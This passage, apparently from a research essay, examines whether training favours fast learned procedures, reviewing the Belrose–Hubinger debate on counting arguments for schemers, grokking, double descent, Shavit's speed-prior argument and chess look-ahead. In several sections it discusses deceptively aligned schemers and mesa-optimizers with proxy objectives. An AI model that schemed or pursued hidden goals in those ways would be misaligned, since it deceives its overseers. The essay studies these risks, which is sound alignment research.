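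In 2024, Nora Belrose rejected speed priors altogether because neural networks have a fixed size. This was in the same debate with Evan Hubinger in which Belrose doubted that networks implement definite algorithms. The debate took place under an essay by Belrose and Pope (2024), *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. The essay disputes the argument that training will probably produce a schemer because schemers can have almost any goal, so possible schemers outnumber possible honest models. It responds that a parallel argument would wrongly predict that trained networks usually fail to generalize, since far more functions fit the training data and fail elsewhere than fit it and generalize.

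Hubinger replied that the parallel relied on counting functions instead of algorithms. In his example, a set of points lies on a straight line. Only one function gives the line, while many others memorise the points. But countless programs compute that one function, including the simplest one with useless comments added, and more programs produce the line than memorise the points.

Belrose objected that such reasoning concerns Turing machine programs, while deep learning adjusts the parameters of "an arithmetic circuit of fixed structure, size, and runtime". Belrose concluded that Solomonoff's prior, speed priors and circuit priors did not apply, and that Hubinger should rely on existing research into how networks generalize. Hubinger answered that it was "trivially easy" to restrict the formalism to algorithms of a fixed size, and reported usually doing so. That branch of the discussion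 ends with Belrose asking for an example, either of Solomonoff's prior with programs of the same length or of a circuit prior with circuits of the same size.

Hubinger and Belrose agreed more elsewhere in the debate than this suggests. Hubinger preferred priors with a cap on total computation and was happy to count actual network parameters, but thought nobody understood them well enough to do it. Hubinger had also given up hope that a circuit prior would rule out deceptive alignment. Belrose suggested using the existing mathematical theory of very wide networks. Hubinger welcomed this, but warned that it would be hard to draw conclusions about deception from that theory.

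For programs, the construction Belrose asked for is indeed easy. Each program is written so that the machine can tell where it ends, then padded with junk to a fixed length of N bits. A program of |p| bits can be padded in 2^(N−|p|) ways. If all 2^N strings are equally likely, the program's total probability is 2^(−|p|), the weight Solomonoff gave it. With N = 20, for example, a 5-bit program accounts for 32,768 strings and a 15-bit program for only 32. So short programs are still favoured even though every string has the same length.

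A similar construction works for circuits. Suppose that a fixed template has G gates with k possible settings each, and that a procedure needs particular settings for only g of them. The other gates can take any setting, so the procedure has k^(G−g) versions, which is a fraction k^(−g) of all configurations of the template. The preference for small circuits thus becomes a preference for procedures that use a small share of the template's capacity.

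The preference for fast programs does not carry over in the same way. We can give every program the same runtime by running the machine for exactly T steps and having programs that finish early wait. This caps runtime by excluding programs that need more than T steps, but among the rest, a program that finishes at step 5 has no more fillings than an equally long program that finishes at step 40. We could still divide each program's weight by the time it takes to produce its answer, but this would be an extra assumption, and we would have to say what in training corresponds to it.

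Fast circuits might still have an advantage if they fitted into the template in more ways than slow ones, but they do not always do so. We can check this by counting the ways to arrange the XORs of the parity example in 12 layers, with the bits in any order and each XOR in any layer after those it depends on. For eight bits, the seven-step chain has about 16 million arrangements and the three-step tree has about 95 million, so the faster procedure has more. For four bits, the slower procedure has more, with 2,640 arrangements for the chain and 1,518 for the tree. The tree allows more choices of layers, but the chain allows more orderings of the bits.

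Belrose was right that restricting the formalism to a fixed size turns the speed preference into a cap on runtime, but wrong to reject circuit priors on the same grounds, because procedures can occupy different shares of a fixed circuit. Hubinger was right that the restriction is easy to make, but that does not make the resulting prior a good model of gradient descent. The count for circuits assumes that unused gates can take any setting without changing the answer, whereas the units of an untrained network send random numbers to the next layer until training silences them or puts them to use. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether training favours procedures that use a small share of the network's capacity.

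### What penalties measure

An explicit penalty is the easiest mechanism to check, because it appears in the training objective. For example, some developers penalise a model for the length of its written answers. A penalty on serial steps inside a forward pass would be harder to apply, because the number of steps is a whole number and a tiny change to the weights almost never alters it. Its gradient is therefore zero nearly everywhere, even though the number differs between networks. Gradient descent needs a smooth substitute, and it can reduce that substitute without reducing the number of steps.

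The most common penalty is weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero. In its simplest form, it adds a multiple of the sum of the squared weights to the loss. With the weights given earlier for the parity example, the squares add up to 63 for the seven-step scan, 63 for the three-step tree and 93 for the one-step count. Weight decay would therefore penalise the scan and the tree equally, and it would penalise the count most, even though the count takes the fewest steps.

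### Grokking on modular addition

In grokking, a network fits its training examples early but fails on new ones, then abruptly starts to generalize after much more training. Experiments on grokking show a network switching from one procedure to another while the computation needed to run it stays the same.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all the training pairs right but failed on the rest. After around 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%.

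The researchers then worked out the method from the weights. For several frequencies *w*, each a multiple of 2π/113, the network does the following:

1. It turns the inputs *a* and *b* into the sines and cosines of *wa* and *wb*.
2. It combines them with trigonometric identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb).
3. It gives each possible answer *c* the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when *c* is the correct remainder.

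The network used five main frequencies, whose scores reinforced one another at the right answer and largely cancelled elsewhere. Removing these frequencies reduced accuracy to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved performance.

Nanda and colleagues followed this mechanism through training and found that the change was less sudden than it looked. The network first memorised the examples, then gradually built the trigonometric method alongside the memorised answers. Finally, weight decay removed the memorised answers, and accuracy jumped during this last phase.

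The hardware performed the same arithmetic for each example throughout training, and both procedures fitted in the same single layer. If the procedures were written as separate programs, memorisation could be a single table lookup, while the trigonometric method would need a series of multiplications. By that measure, training moved from a faster procedure to a slower one.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attributed the change to efficiency, but their definition of efficiency does not include running time. They call a circuit more efficient if it produces equally large logits with a smaller parameter norm. Logits are the scores a network gives to possible answers before converting them into probabilities, and the parameter norm is the square root of the sum of the squared parameters.

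Their explanation starts from the loss, which is

L = cross-entropy + α × ½‖θ‖²,

where ‖θ‖ is the parameter norm and α sets the strength of weight decay. Even when a network gets every training example right, larger logits reduce the cross-entropy further, because they make the correct answers more confident. But larger logits normally require larger weights, which the second term charges for. If two circuits fit the data, gradient descent can lower the total by strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other. Grokking occurs when the more efficient circuit is also the slower one to learn.

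A circuit that memorises needs more parameter norm for each extra training example, while one that has learned the rule does not. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted a critical training set size, below which memorising is more efficient. To test this, they continued training networks that had already generalised, using only a small part of the data. Below the critical size, the networks went back to memorising, and their accuracy on pairs outside the training set fell to nearly zero. As the theory predicted, the drop came at almost the same size whatever the strength of weight decay. Close to the critical size, at least 6 of 200 networks trained from scratch settled at middling accuracy, apparently with a mixture of both circuits.

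The network's return to memorising after training examples are removed is particularly hard to explain by speed. Removing examples does not shorten the trigonometric calculation, and it hardly affects the time needed to look up an answer, so a simple preference for the faster procedure should have favoured the same one before and after. Removing examples does reduce how much the memorising circuit has to store.

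*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, still presents grokking as a competition between circuits of different efficiency. But parameter norm cannot fully explain grokking. Varma and colleagues acknowledged that grokking sometimes occurs without weight decay, and suspected that gradient descent has another bias with a similar effect. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) cites experiments on modular addition in which the norm rose as the network began to generalize.

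In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025), Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau replaced weight decay with penalties that favour sparse weights or low-rank weight matrices. Both penalties also produced grokking, and the ordinary parameter norm increased under the sparsity penalty. They proved that, under certain conditions, the grokking delay is inversely proportional to the learning rate times the penalty strength.

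Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tested the role of the norm by holding it fixed during training. Their networks generalized at every level they tried between 85% and 115% of the norm at which generalization normally occurred, but each increase of ten percentage points roughly doubled the time they took to generalize. The effect changed in networks with layer normalization, which rescales the numbers passing between layers, so it may not carry over to large language models.

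The disagreement is about whether norm, sparsity, rank or some other bias explains the change. None of these is a measure of how long the learned procedure takes.

### Optimizers and spare capacity

The training method can affect how much of the network an algorithm occupies, even when the algorithm stays the same. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons to add modulo 31. They used Adam, a common optimizer that scales each parameter's update according to its recent gradients. The trained networks used the equivalent of about 154 neurons in the first hidden layer, judging by the size of the neurons' outgoing weights.

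The researchers then changed only the gradients, rescaling them before passing them to Adam so that every neuron in this layer received a signal of the same size. The networks learned the same trigonometric method but spread it over about 254 neurons. Training loss stayed within a few percent of its previous value, and accuracy on new pairs fell from 99.8% to 97.6%. The gap was much wider in layers of 2,048 neurons, where the method used 332 neurons without rescaling and 2,046 with it.

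The difference came from the balance between weight decay and learning. In the original setup, weight decay acts on every neuron, but some neurons receive only a weak learning signal to counter it, so their outgoing weights shrink almost to zero. When Sager and colleagues left the gradients unchanged and adjusted each neuron's decay to match its signal, the method again spread over nearly the whole layer.

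They found a similar pattern in a language model with 30 million parameters. With Adam and ordinary weight decay, 24% of the units in its feedforward layers were nearly unused. With AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient, the figure was 0.9%.

These results show a real bias towards using a small share of the network's capacity, but it depends on the optimizer and on how the optimizer applies weight decay, so a general claim that training favours compact procedures is too broad. The results are also not evidence that training favours speed, because the compact and spread-out networks used the same algorithm and took the same amount of computation to run.

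The same experiments give a rough idea of how much spare neurons help later learning. When Sager and colleagues retrained the networks on subtraction, the compact ones took 640 passes through the data to reach 90% accuracy, the spread-out ones took 1,540, and new networks took 1,410. Removing the nearly unused neurons from the compact networks before retraining almost doubled the time they needed, so a large part of their advantage came from having spare neurons. The advantage was specific to subtraction, which can reuse the frequencies learned for addition. On multiplication, both compact and spread-out networks did worse than new ones.

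Spreading addition over the whole layer therefore took up neurons that subtraction could have used, but subtraction was not yet part of training. Gradient descent follows the slope of the current loss, so it could not have freed those neurons to make subtraction easier later. If the network had learned both tasks together, any shortage of neurons would have raised the loss, and gradient descent could have responded.

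The size of the shortage also matters. In the parity example, replacing the 14-unit tree with the eight-unit count would free six units out of 24,576. Unless the other computations were very short of units, the improvement would probably be too small for training to act on. This tolerance for small losses is known as slack. Varma and colleagues mentioned that circuits may also have to share a narrow channel between layers, or may interfere with one another's signals. Both problems would favour procedures that take up less space.

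Opportunity cost can also apply to serial steps, but only if a later computation depends on the result. If an answer is ready at layer 7 of 12, a computation that depends on it has five layers left. Finishing at layer 3 would leave nine, which helps only if the later computation can use more than five. Anyone arguing that opportunity cost favours fast procedures therefore needs to identify the later computation and show that it could use more layers than it has.

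## What comparisons between networks of different sizes show about speed

A charge for execution cost cancels out within one fixed-compute network, but networks of different sizes do differ in cost. To include the choice between them in the Bayesian weighting, let A stand for the architecture and C_A for the cost of running it:

p(θ, A|D) ∝ p(D|θ, A) p(θ|A) p(A) exp(−λC_A),

where p(A) is the weight of the architecture before the data come in. Between architectures A and B, a factor of exp(−λ(C_A − C_B)) remains, and it favours the cheaper one.

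Cost can therefore influence which network a developer trains. It doesn't follow that the cheaper network learns a faster procedure.

### Hubinger's argument from double descent

Evan Hubinger compared networks of different sizes in *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022), an essay on whether a speed prior could make AI systems safer. Hubinger thought that moving towards speed would probably help, but worried that the resulting systems would perform badly. One reason for the worry was the following argument:

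1. Larger networks need more computation to run, so size is a reasonable proxy for speed.
2. Using a speed prior therefore amounts to choosing the smallest network that fits the training data.
3. Experiments show that such networks do unusually badly on new data.
4. So speed priors generalize badly.

The experiments concern double descent, a pattern in how errors change as networks grow. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers called ResNets on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. They randomly gave 15% of the training pictures a wrong label and trained networks of many widths for 4,000 passes through the data. Width is the number of filters, or pattern detectors, in the first group of layers, and later groups have two, four and eight times as many. The standard network has a width of 64.

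As the width increased, the error on new pictures fell, rose to a peak, and then fell again. The peak came at about the interpolation threshold, the size at which a network can only just fit all its training labels, including the wrong ones. Nakkiran and colleagues suggested that a network of this size has effectively only one way to fit the labels, and that fitting the wrong ones badly distorts what it learns from the rest. A larger network can fit the labels in many ways, and gradient descent tends to find a good one.

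*Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) found that, with 20% of the labels wrong, ResNets first fitted the CIFAR-10 training set at a width of 18. The error on new pictures peaked slightly below this threshold, so the smallest network that fits the data is not always the one with the highest error.

The third step also depends on how developers train the network. Nakkiran and colleagues found a plateau instead of a peak when all the CIFAR-10 labels were correct, but they found peaks without wrong labels on a harder set of pictures with 100 categories and on translation. OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, a short account of the same work, describes the peak in such cases as smaller and easy to miss. Stopping training early, when the error on held-out data was lowest, usually removed the peak.

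Hubinger repeated the argument later that year in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), this time using the translation results. Hubinger took them to show that real-world data follow a simplicity prior rather than a speed prior, and predicted that developers would move away from speed as they sought models that generalize better. The talk also describes speed in machine learning as traditionally "more of a hard cap than a soft bias", because a model's size limits how long it can run. That description fits a fixed-compute network, but it weakens the argument, since a cap does not make a network use the fastest procedure that fits within it.

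### Width is not depth

A commenter on *Musings on the Speed Prior* objected to the first step. The double descent experiments varied network width, and the commenter said that networks of the same depth run at about the same speed.

Widening the ResNets adds far more arithmetic than serial steps. Most of their arithmetic grows with the square of the width, because each filter takes input from every filter in the previous layer. Going from a width of 18 to 64 therefore multiplies the arithmetic by about (64/18)², or nearly 13, while the number of layers stays at 18. By the finer count of serial steps that Brown-Cohen and colleagues use, most layers need only two extra rounds of addition, because they have about 3.6 times as many numbers to add up. The translation networks also kept the same number of layers, and differed only in the length of the list of numbers for each token and the width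 of the feedforward layers.

Hubinger had already conceded much of this in the essay, which sets out arguments for and against speed priors in turn. In reply to the double descent argument, Hubinger granted that it seems to hold for total computation but not for depth, and cited scaling research which found that networks with very different ratios of width to depth perform about equally well. Developers could then penalise depth heavily without losing much performance. They would have to give up speed priors based on circuit size or average running time, but could keep those based on circuit depth or maximum running time.

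In *Increasing Depth Leads to U-Shaped Test Risk in Over-parameterized Convolutional Networks*, Nichani, Radhakrishnan and Uhler (2020) trained ResNets with 10 to 100 layers on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images, keeping the width fixed. At a width of 64, every network classified all its training images correctly. The loss on new images fell as depth increased, then rose beyond a certain depth. They saw the same U-shape at widths of 32 and 16.

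Adding filters and adding layers both increase the computation needed to run a network. Past the interpolation threshold, however, extra width reduced the error, while extra depth eventually increased it. This is a problem for using size as a proxy for speed, because knowing which of two networks takes more computation is not enough to tell which will generalize better. The experiment doesn't show what happens at the smallest depth that can fit the data, because at a width of 64 even the 10-layer network was already deeper than that.

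### Neither measure counts the steps of the procedure

Hubinger's proxy measures the size of the network and the commenter's measures its depth. Neither measures how many steps the learned procedure takes.

The parity network shows how choosing a smaller network can exclude a fast procedure. Suppose a developer narrows each of its 12 layers from 2,048 hidden units to two. The arithmetic falls from about 75 million operations per token to about 25 million. The table, which takes one serial step, no longer fits because it needs 128 units and the whole network now has 24. The running scan, which takes seven serial steps, fits exactly as before. The count and the tree also still fit, but they finish later because the count has to spread its eight units over four layers and the tree has to spread its seven XORs over seven layers.

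Depth is a better guide because it limits the number of serial steps, but a network may not use all the steps it has. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports experiments that altered the computation inside trained language models and tracked the effects on later layers. In the second half of their layers, the models did not build further on intermediate results from earlier layers. Harder inputs did not lead to deeper processing either. Between two models with different numbers of layers, the layers that matched best were at the same relative position, such as halfway through. The researchers concluded that the deeper model merely spreads the same kind of computation over more layers.

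If that is right, a developer who replaces a 40-layer model with a 20-layer one may get much the same procedure packed into fewer layers. The developer would have to examine the models' internal computation to find out whether the number of dependent steps has changed.

### Most large models never reach the threshold

Another objection is to the second step, which assumes that some of the available networks fit their training data. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith reports that the alignment researcher Rohin Shah replied to Hubinger's argument by pointing out that current models do not fit their training data.

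Shah had made a similar point in a 2019 comment on Hubinger's *Inductive biases stick around* (2019). That essay argues that larger networks can be simpler than smaller ones in the sense that matters for generalization, because past the interpolation threshold they do better while fitting the same data. Shah was not convinced that double descent occurs in most realistic settings. Shah also expected powerful AI systems to be "severely underparameterized", meaning that they would have far too few parameters to fit all their data, in which case what happens past the threshold would hardly matter.

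This is a strong objection to the double descent argument. If no network within the compute budget fits the data exactly, nobody can select the smallest one that does. A developer who cares about speed has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a network that takes less compute to run, and the peak at the threshold has no bearing on that decision.

The objection does not show that speed comes without a loss of performance. Below the threshold, larger networks usually perform better because they can learn more. Hubinger gave this as a separate reason for doubting speed priors, noting that developers keep building bigger models because they do better. That reason does not depend on double descent, but it concerns the performance lost by using a small network, not the speed of the algorithm the network runs.

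### Shavit's argument from developers' budgets

Yonadav Shavit, an AI researcher, took a more favourable view in *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022). Shavit accepted that networks run for a fixed number of layers, which standard gradient descent cannot adjust, but argued that the pressure towards speed comes from developers, who have limited time or computing power for each project.

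In Shavit's example, developers can run a network several times in a row before it acts, with each run, or rollout, starting from the results of the last. If a project has a total budget of B rollouts and uses *r* per training episode, it can run B/*r* episodes. Doubling *r* halves the number of episodes the network can learn from, so developers have a reason to keep *r* low.

Two further considerations support the same conclusion. Research on board games suggests that planning for longer brings diminishing returns. New chips mostly do more operations at once rather than finishing each one faster, so long chains of dependent steps remain slow. The point about chips applies specifically to serial steps, whereas a limited budget of money or processor time also gives developers a reason to make their networks narrower.

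Shavit proposed a way to use this pressure deliberately:

1. Start with a small number of rollouts per action and train the network.
2. If it performs well enough, stop.
3. If not, add a few rollouts, train further, and check again.

The number of rollouts stays fixed during each gradient descent update. The people running the project, or a program they have written, change it between updates. The procedure therefore selects among limits on the number of serial steps. Adding rollouts is a cleaner way to raise that limit than adding layers, because rollouts reuse the same weights and so add no parameters.

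The parity task shows what this kind of selection achieves. For simplicity, suppose the developer adds ordinary layers of 2,048 hidden units each and tries a depth of four before a depth of eight.

| | Four layers | Eight layers |
|---|---|---|
| Execution cost per token | 25 million operations | 50 million operations |
| Count (1 step) | Fits | Fits |
| Table (1 step) | Fits | Fits |
| Tree (3 steps) | Fits | Fits |
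| Running scan (7 steps) | Does not fit | Fits |

If the four-layer network learns the task, the developer stops there and has ruled out the scan. The same budget covers about twice as many training examples as it would with eight layers. But choosing four layers does not favour the one-step count over the three-step tree, since both fit in four layers and each takes 25 million operations. Starting with eight layers would not have favoured the tree over the scan either.

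A survey of many trained networks could make gradient descent appear to favour fast procedures strongly even when it doesn't. Suppose that three-quarters of developers use four layers, which are too few for the scan, and the rest use eight. Suppose also that the eight-layer networks learn the slower scan half the time and the faster tree half the time. Only one network in eight would then contain the scan, even though gradient descent was equally likely to produce either procedure in networks that could hold both.

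For any fixed number of rollouts, Shavit expected the network to learn the simplest program that can do the task in the time available. On this account, a program has to be fast enough to fit under the cap, but being faster than that gives it no further advantage. Shavit then used this to compare honest and deceptive programs, which raises separate questions about how many steps each one needs.

The cap excludes more slow procedures when training finds the fast ones reliably. In the parity experiments by Liu and colleagues, a typical two-layer transformer did much worse than the best one. A developer who trained only one two-layer network and got a typical result would probably add layers, even though two were enough. The final network would then be deeper than the task requires, which would leave room for slower procedures. Training several networks at each depth before adding layers would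 reduce this problem, but it would use some of the compute that the method is supposed to save.

Shavit and Hubinger also disagreed about how low a cap would be practical. Shavit thought a moderate limit would barely reduce performance and would leave more computing power for training. Hubinger expected competition to push developers towards models that can compute for longer. Developers could settle this by measuring performance at different depths or numbers of rollouts within the same budget. They would then know which procedures a practical cap would exclude, but not which of the remaining ones gradient descent will find.

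## Checking the argument that speed pressure favours heuristics over search

Pressure towards speed seems likely to remove search first, because search has to work through candidates that a heuristic skips. If training disfavoured search, it would also disfavour mesa-optimizers, which search by definition. One of the two main arguments for this conclusion assumes that training penalises a model for its running time. The other holds that a search uses up parts of the network that could do something more useful.

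### Heuristics as work done in advance

Hubinger and colleagues argued that doing well at a task takes some minimum amount of optimization, which they measured by how many times one must halve the set of possible policies. This work can be divided between training, which tunes heuristics in advance, and the trained model, which searches afresh for each input. A penalty on running time applies only to the model's share, so it favours doing more of the work in advance.

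Suppose a search takes 30 serial steps, a heuristic takes 5, and the training objective adds a penalty of λ per step. The objective then favours the search only if its task loss is more than 25λ lower than the heuristic's. If λ is large, the objective favours the heuristic even when its answers are noticeably worse. Hubinger and colleagues expected a penalty on description length to favour search instead, because a short search procedure can replace a long list of rules. They also conjectured that the smallest or shallowest circuit for a problem can never be a mesa-optimizer.

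This reasoning is sound wherever such a penalty exists. But ordinary training of a fixed-compute network includes no charge for serial steps, and neither does Hubinger and colleagues' own model of when search pays off. In that model, an environment contains N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training has P bits of optimization to spend, where one bit halves the set of policies. Producing a model that can do *x* bits of optimization for itself uses up f(*x*) of them, and training has to spread the rest over all N situations. Each situation therefore gets

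(P − f(x))/N + x

bits in total, and the model assumes that training will find the *x* that makes this as large as possible.

For example, suppose P is 10,000, each bit of search ability takes 100 bits of training, and the network has room for at most 10 bits of search ability. With 10 kinds of situation, heuristics alone provide 1,000 bits for each, while a model that searches gets 910. With 1,000 kinds, heuristics alone provide 10 bits for each and the searching model gets 19. So search does better when the environment is varied enough, here with more than 100 kinds of situation.

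Running time enters the model only through the upper limit on *x*. Hubinger and colleagues mentioned this limit in a footnote, explaining that a learned algorithm has limited computing power. Below the limit, the model includes no penalty for the time spent searching.

### A deadline is a cap

Hubinger and colleagues used different language when discussing statefulness, a model's ability to save information and use it later. They argued that statefulness favours mesa-optimizers because it reduces the "implicit penalty on time complexity" that arises when every computation must finish by the time the output is due.

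A deadline of this kind only caps runtime, so it gives a faster heuristic no advantage over a search that meets the deadline and gives the same answers. Memory raises the cap and makes longer searches possible. If a network with 50 layers can pass intermediate results to its next run, four runs allow a computation of up to 200 layers. An actual penalty on runtime would still increase with each of those 200 steps.

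Hubinger and colleagues were therefore right that memory makes search more likely, but it helps only searches that need more than 50 layers. A deadline does resemble a penalty in one case, when a search gives better answers the longer it runs. Stopping such a search after 50 layers makes its answers worse, and a heuristic may do better. But the search is at a disadvantage because it is missing later steps, and the steps it completed don't count against it.

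### Why a time penalty could favour worse objectives

Even a genuine penalty on runtime might not make models safer. Hubinger and colleagues called it a "double-edged sword" because it could make mesa-optimizers rarer but make any that arise more likely to have the wrong objective. A mesa-optimizer that pursues exactly the intended objective has to work out which outcomes serve that objective each time it runs. Training can save it this work by giving it a proxy, a simpler goal that usually correlates with the intended one.

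Their example is evolution, which selected humans for spreading their genes but left them caring about food, company and physical comfort. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Caring about pain directly takes much less computation.

Under a time penalty, training can favour the proxy because it takes less time, even if it leads to somewhat worse results. Hubinger and colleagues added that a proxy can free computation for better planning. That benefit doesn't depend on a time penalty, so it can also apply in a fixed-compute network. Suppose a model with 50 layers needs the first 20 to work out which outcomes serve its objective before it can plan. A built-in proxy would give it 50 layers for planning instead of 30. That helps only if planning improves beyond 30 layers and the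 network cannot work out the right outcomes and plan in parallel. If it can, working out the outcomes uses units but adds no steps.

### Vendrov's argument from a fixed budget

Ivan Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, argued against the idea that training favours search because search is compact. The argument does not depend on a time penalty. Vendrov replied that short programs mainly appeal to human programmers, whose time costs more than the computer's. In an extreme case, the shortest sorting program is probably bogosort, which is hopelessly slow because it shuffles a list at random until the list happens to be in order.

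Deep learning, by contrast, optimizes the settings of a computation whose size the developers have already chosen. Vendrov's example was a network limited to 50 sequential steps, with up to 100 million multiply-adds per step, or 5 billion in total. Intermediate results have to fit in 100 kilobytes of memory.

To estimate the resources a search would use, suppose that evaluating one candidate takes 5 serial steps of 10 million multiply-adds each, and 10 kilobytes of memory.

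| Candidates evaluated at once | Candidates evaluated in 50 steps | Arithmetic and memory used | Left for other computations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10% | 90% |
| 5 | 50 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 100 | 100% | Nothing |

The hardware performs 5 billion multiply-adds in every row, and each search takes 50 serial steps. The rows differ only in how much capacity is left for other computations. Vendrov argued that a network could use this capacity to run a better policy directly, and that gradient descent favours short programs too weakly, if at all, to make up for losing it.

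This argument is about opportunity cost, so it does not infer the speed of the learned procedure from the compute needed to run the network. Vendrov made this explicit when a commenter asked how the argument related to work on minimal circuits, answering that gradient descent does not select for low time complexity; "it holds time & space complexity fixed, while selecting for low L2 norm". Weight decay penalises the L2 norm of the parameters, and in the parity example the procedure with the fewest steps had the largest norm.

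The argument still needs two assumptions. First, the network's capacity must be limited, because a search that uses otherwise idle units takes no space from heuristics. Second, heuristics must improve performance more than search would in the same space, which depends on the task. Vendrov accepted that training might favour search in domains with few regularities to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes, where no shortcut exists and a bias towards simplicity could favour search.

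Vendrov listed other exceptions. The argument does not cover control, in which a system responds to the gap between the current state and a desired one, as a thermostat does. Future training methods might also favour short descriptions more strongly, as evolution did, because the genome is far too small to specify a brain in detail.

Limited model size can even favour search. Hubinger and colleagues argued that it pushes training towards compressed policies, such as search, because they get more performance out of the same parameters. Vendrov's argument also concerns what else a network could do with a limited resource, but the resource is computation and working memory rather than parameters. A recurrent network can reuse one set of weights for 20 rounds of search, so the extra rounds add computation but no parameters. An ordinary transformer has different weights in every layer, so 20 rounds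 in sequence need 20 copies of the search procedure, which removes much of the saving in parameters.

### Wentworth's reply and the meaning of search

Vendrov used "search" to mean a process that evaluates a number of candidates and returns the best one. John Wentworth (2022) objected in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* that good search mostly does not work like that. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store looks for a gap in their calendar, picks a shop near wherever they will be, and remembers that the frozen food has to get home. They do not imagine hundreds of complete trips and compare them.

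Wentworth defined general-purpose search as a process that takes in a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan for it. Such a process can save computation in two ways:

- It can split a problem into subproblems and apply the same process to each.
- It can ignore most of a problem's constraints, solve the easier problem that remains, and use the answer as a guide. In a maze, for instance, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance to the exit, which suggests where to look first.

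Splitting a search into subproblems can greatly reduce the work. Suppose a route from Los Angeles to Seattle passes through three towns, with ten options for each. Checking every complete route means checking 1,000 routes of four legs each, or 4,000 legs. A planner who finds the best way to each town in turn checks only 10 + 100 + 100 + 10 = 220 legs. All the legs within a stage can be checked in parallel, so only the four stages have to run one after another.

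That weakens Vendrov's argument considerably, because we can't infer how long a well-designed search would take from how long it takes to evaluate whole candidates one by one. Vendrov partly conceded this in the comments, agreeing that a general method for generating heuristics was a strong reason to expect something like A*, a standard path-finding algorithm that uses estimates such as straight-line distance to decide where to look next. But Vendrov thought that the advantage of reusing one process on many subproblems would matter only in recurrent networks, which fits the point about copies.

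Vendrov still rejected the claim that training favours compact policies, arguing that if it did, people should be able to compress a model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but in practice performance dropped sharply after a factor of about two. Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, replied that being free to vary half the parameters would already be a lot of freedom, and that this freedom might not take the form of individual parameters one can delete. A network that works almost as well at half the size was not very short of room, which is also relevant to opportunity cost.

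Vendrov and Wentworth never agreed on what "search" means. Vendrov complained that Wentworth's definition would include Gauss–Jordan elimination, which solves a set of linear equations without trying out possible solutions. Wentworth thought the arguments about mesa-optimizers had always been about general problem-solving. *Searching for Search* (2022) goes further and argues that researchers do not really know what search is, since the space of search algorithms seems much larger than the familiar examples suggest.

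Vendrov's narrower definition is more useful for checking claims about speed, because it gives a number of candidates, and one can estimate how much computation they require. But a result about that kind of search does not carry over to general problem-solving, because training could disfavour comparing thousands of candidates and still produce a capable planner.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

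Chess is a good test because the two sides made opposite guesses about it. Hubinger and colleagues thought a network trained to play chess well without built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. Vendrov expected the policy network of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, did not search when choosing a move by itself. Vendrov was less sure of this case than of others, because such a network learns to imitate the results of a search.

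*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) examines the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a program similar to AlphaZero. Leela normally combines this network with a hand-written search that runs it on many positions, but the paper studies the network alone. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. It chooses a move in one forward pass and has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. Like AlphaZero's network, it learned from the results of searches, in this case by an earlier version of Leela.

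The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a smaller version did not. They then looked for signs of the third move in the best line of play, counting both players' moves. If the network looks ahead to find its answer, information about the third move should influence its choice of the first.

To test this, they changed a position slightly, such as by adding or removing a piece, so that the best move was different. They ran the network on the altered position, copied its internal numbers for one square at one layer, and inserted them into a run on the original position. Inserting them at the third move's target square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Inserting them at the most sensitive unrelated square lowered the log odds by only 0.55.

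An attention head in layer 12 often carried information from the third move's target square back to the first move's. Cutting this connection, one of about 1.5 million in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A simple classifier also predicted the third move's target square from the network's internal numbers with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

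All of this happened within 15 layers. Information about the third move mattered most around layers 10 and 11, and the first move's target square became most important after layer 12. Within each layer, the network updated all 64 squares and ran 24 attention heads in parallel. Some heads followed the movements of particular pieces, so the network could simultaneously process the possible next moves of a knight and a rook.

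Hand-written search increases the total time spent running the network, but internal look-ahead does not. A program that considers 10,000 positions before it moves has to run its network up to 10,000 times, and developers can reduce the time this takes.

Jenner and colleagues tested whether Leela's network looks ahead along one line of play, but not whether it compares several. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended their methods and found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. Cruz also found evidence that it considers more than one sequence of moves, though how far it looks ahead varies greatly with the position.

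Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, studied how a newer version of Leela's network handles competing moves. They broke its computation into features, which are patterns of activity with a recognisable meaning, such as "squares the opponent's rook defends". For the network's top two moves in each position, they identified the 100 features that most influenced each move. On average, 7% of the combined features appeared in both sets. When the network strongly preferred one move, the figure was under 2%. Removing a feature also affected later features for the same move far more than those for the rival move.

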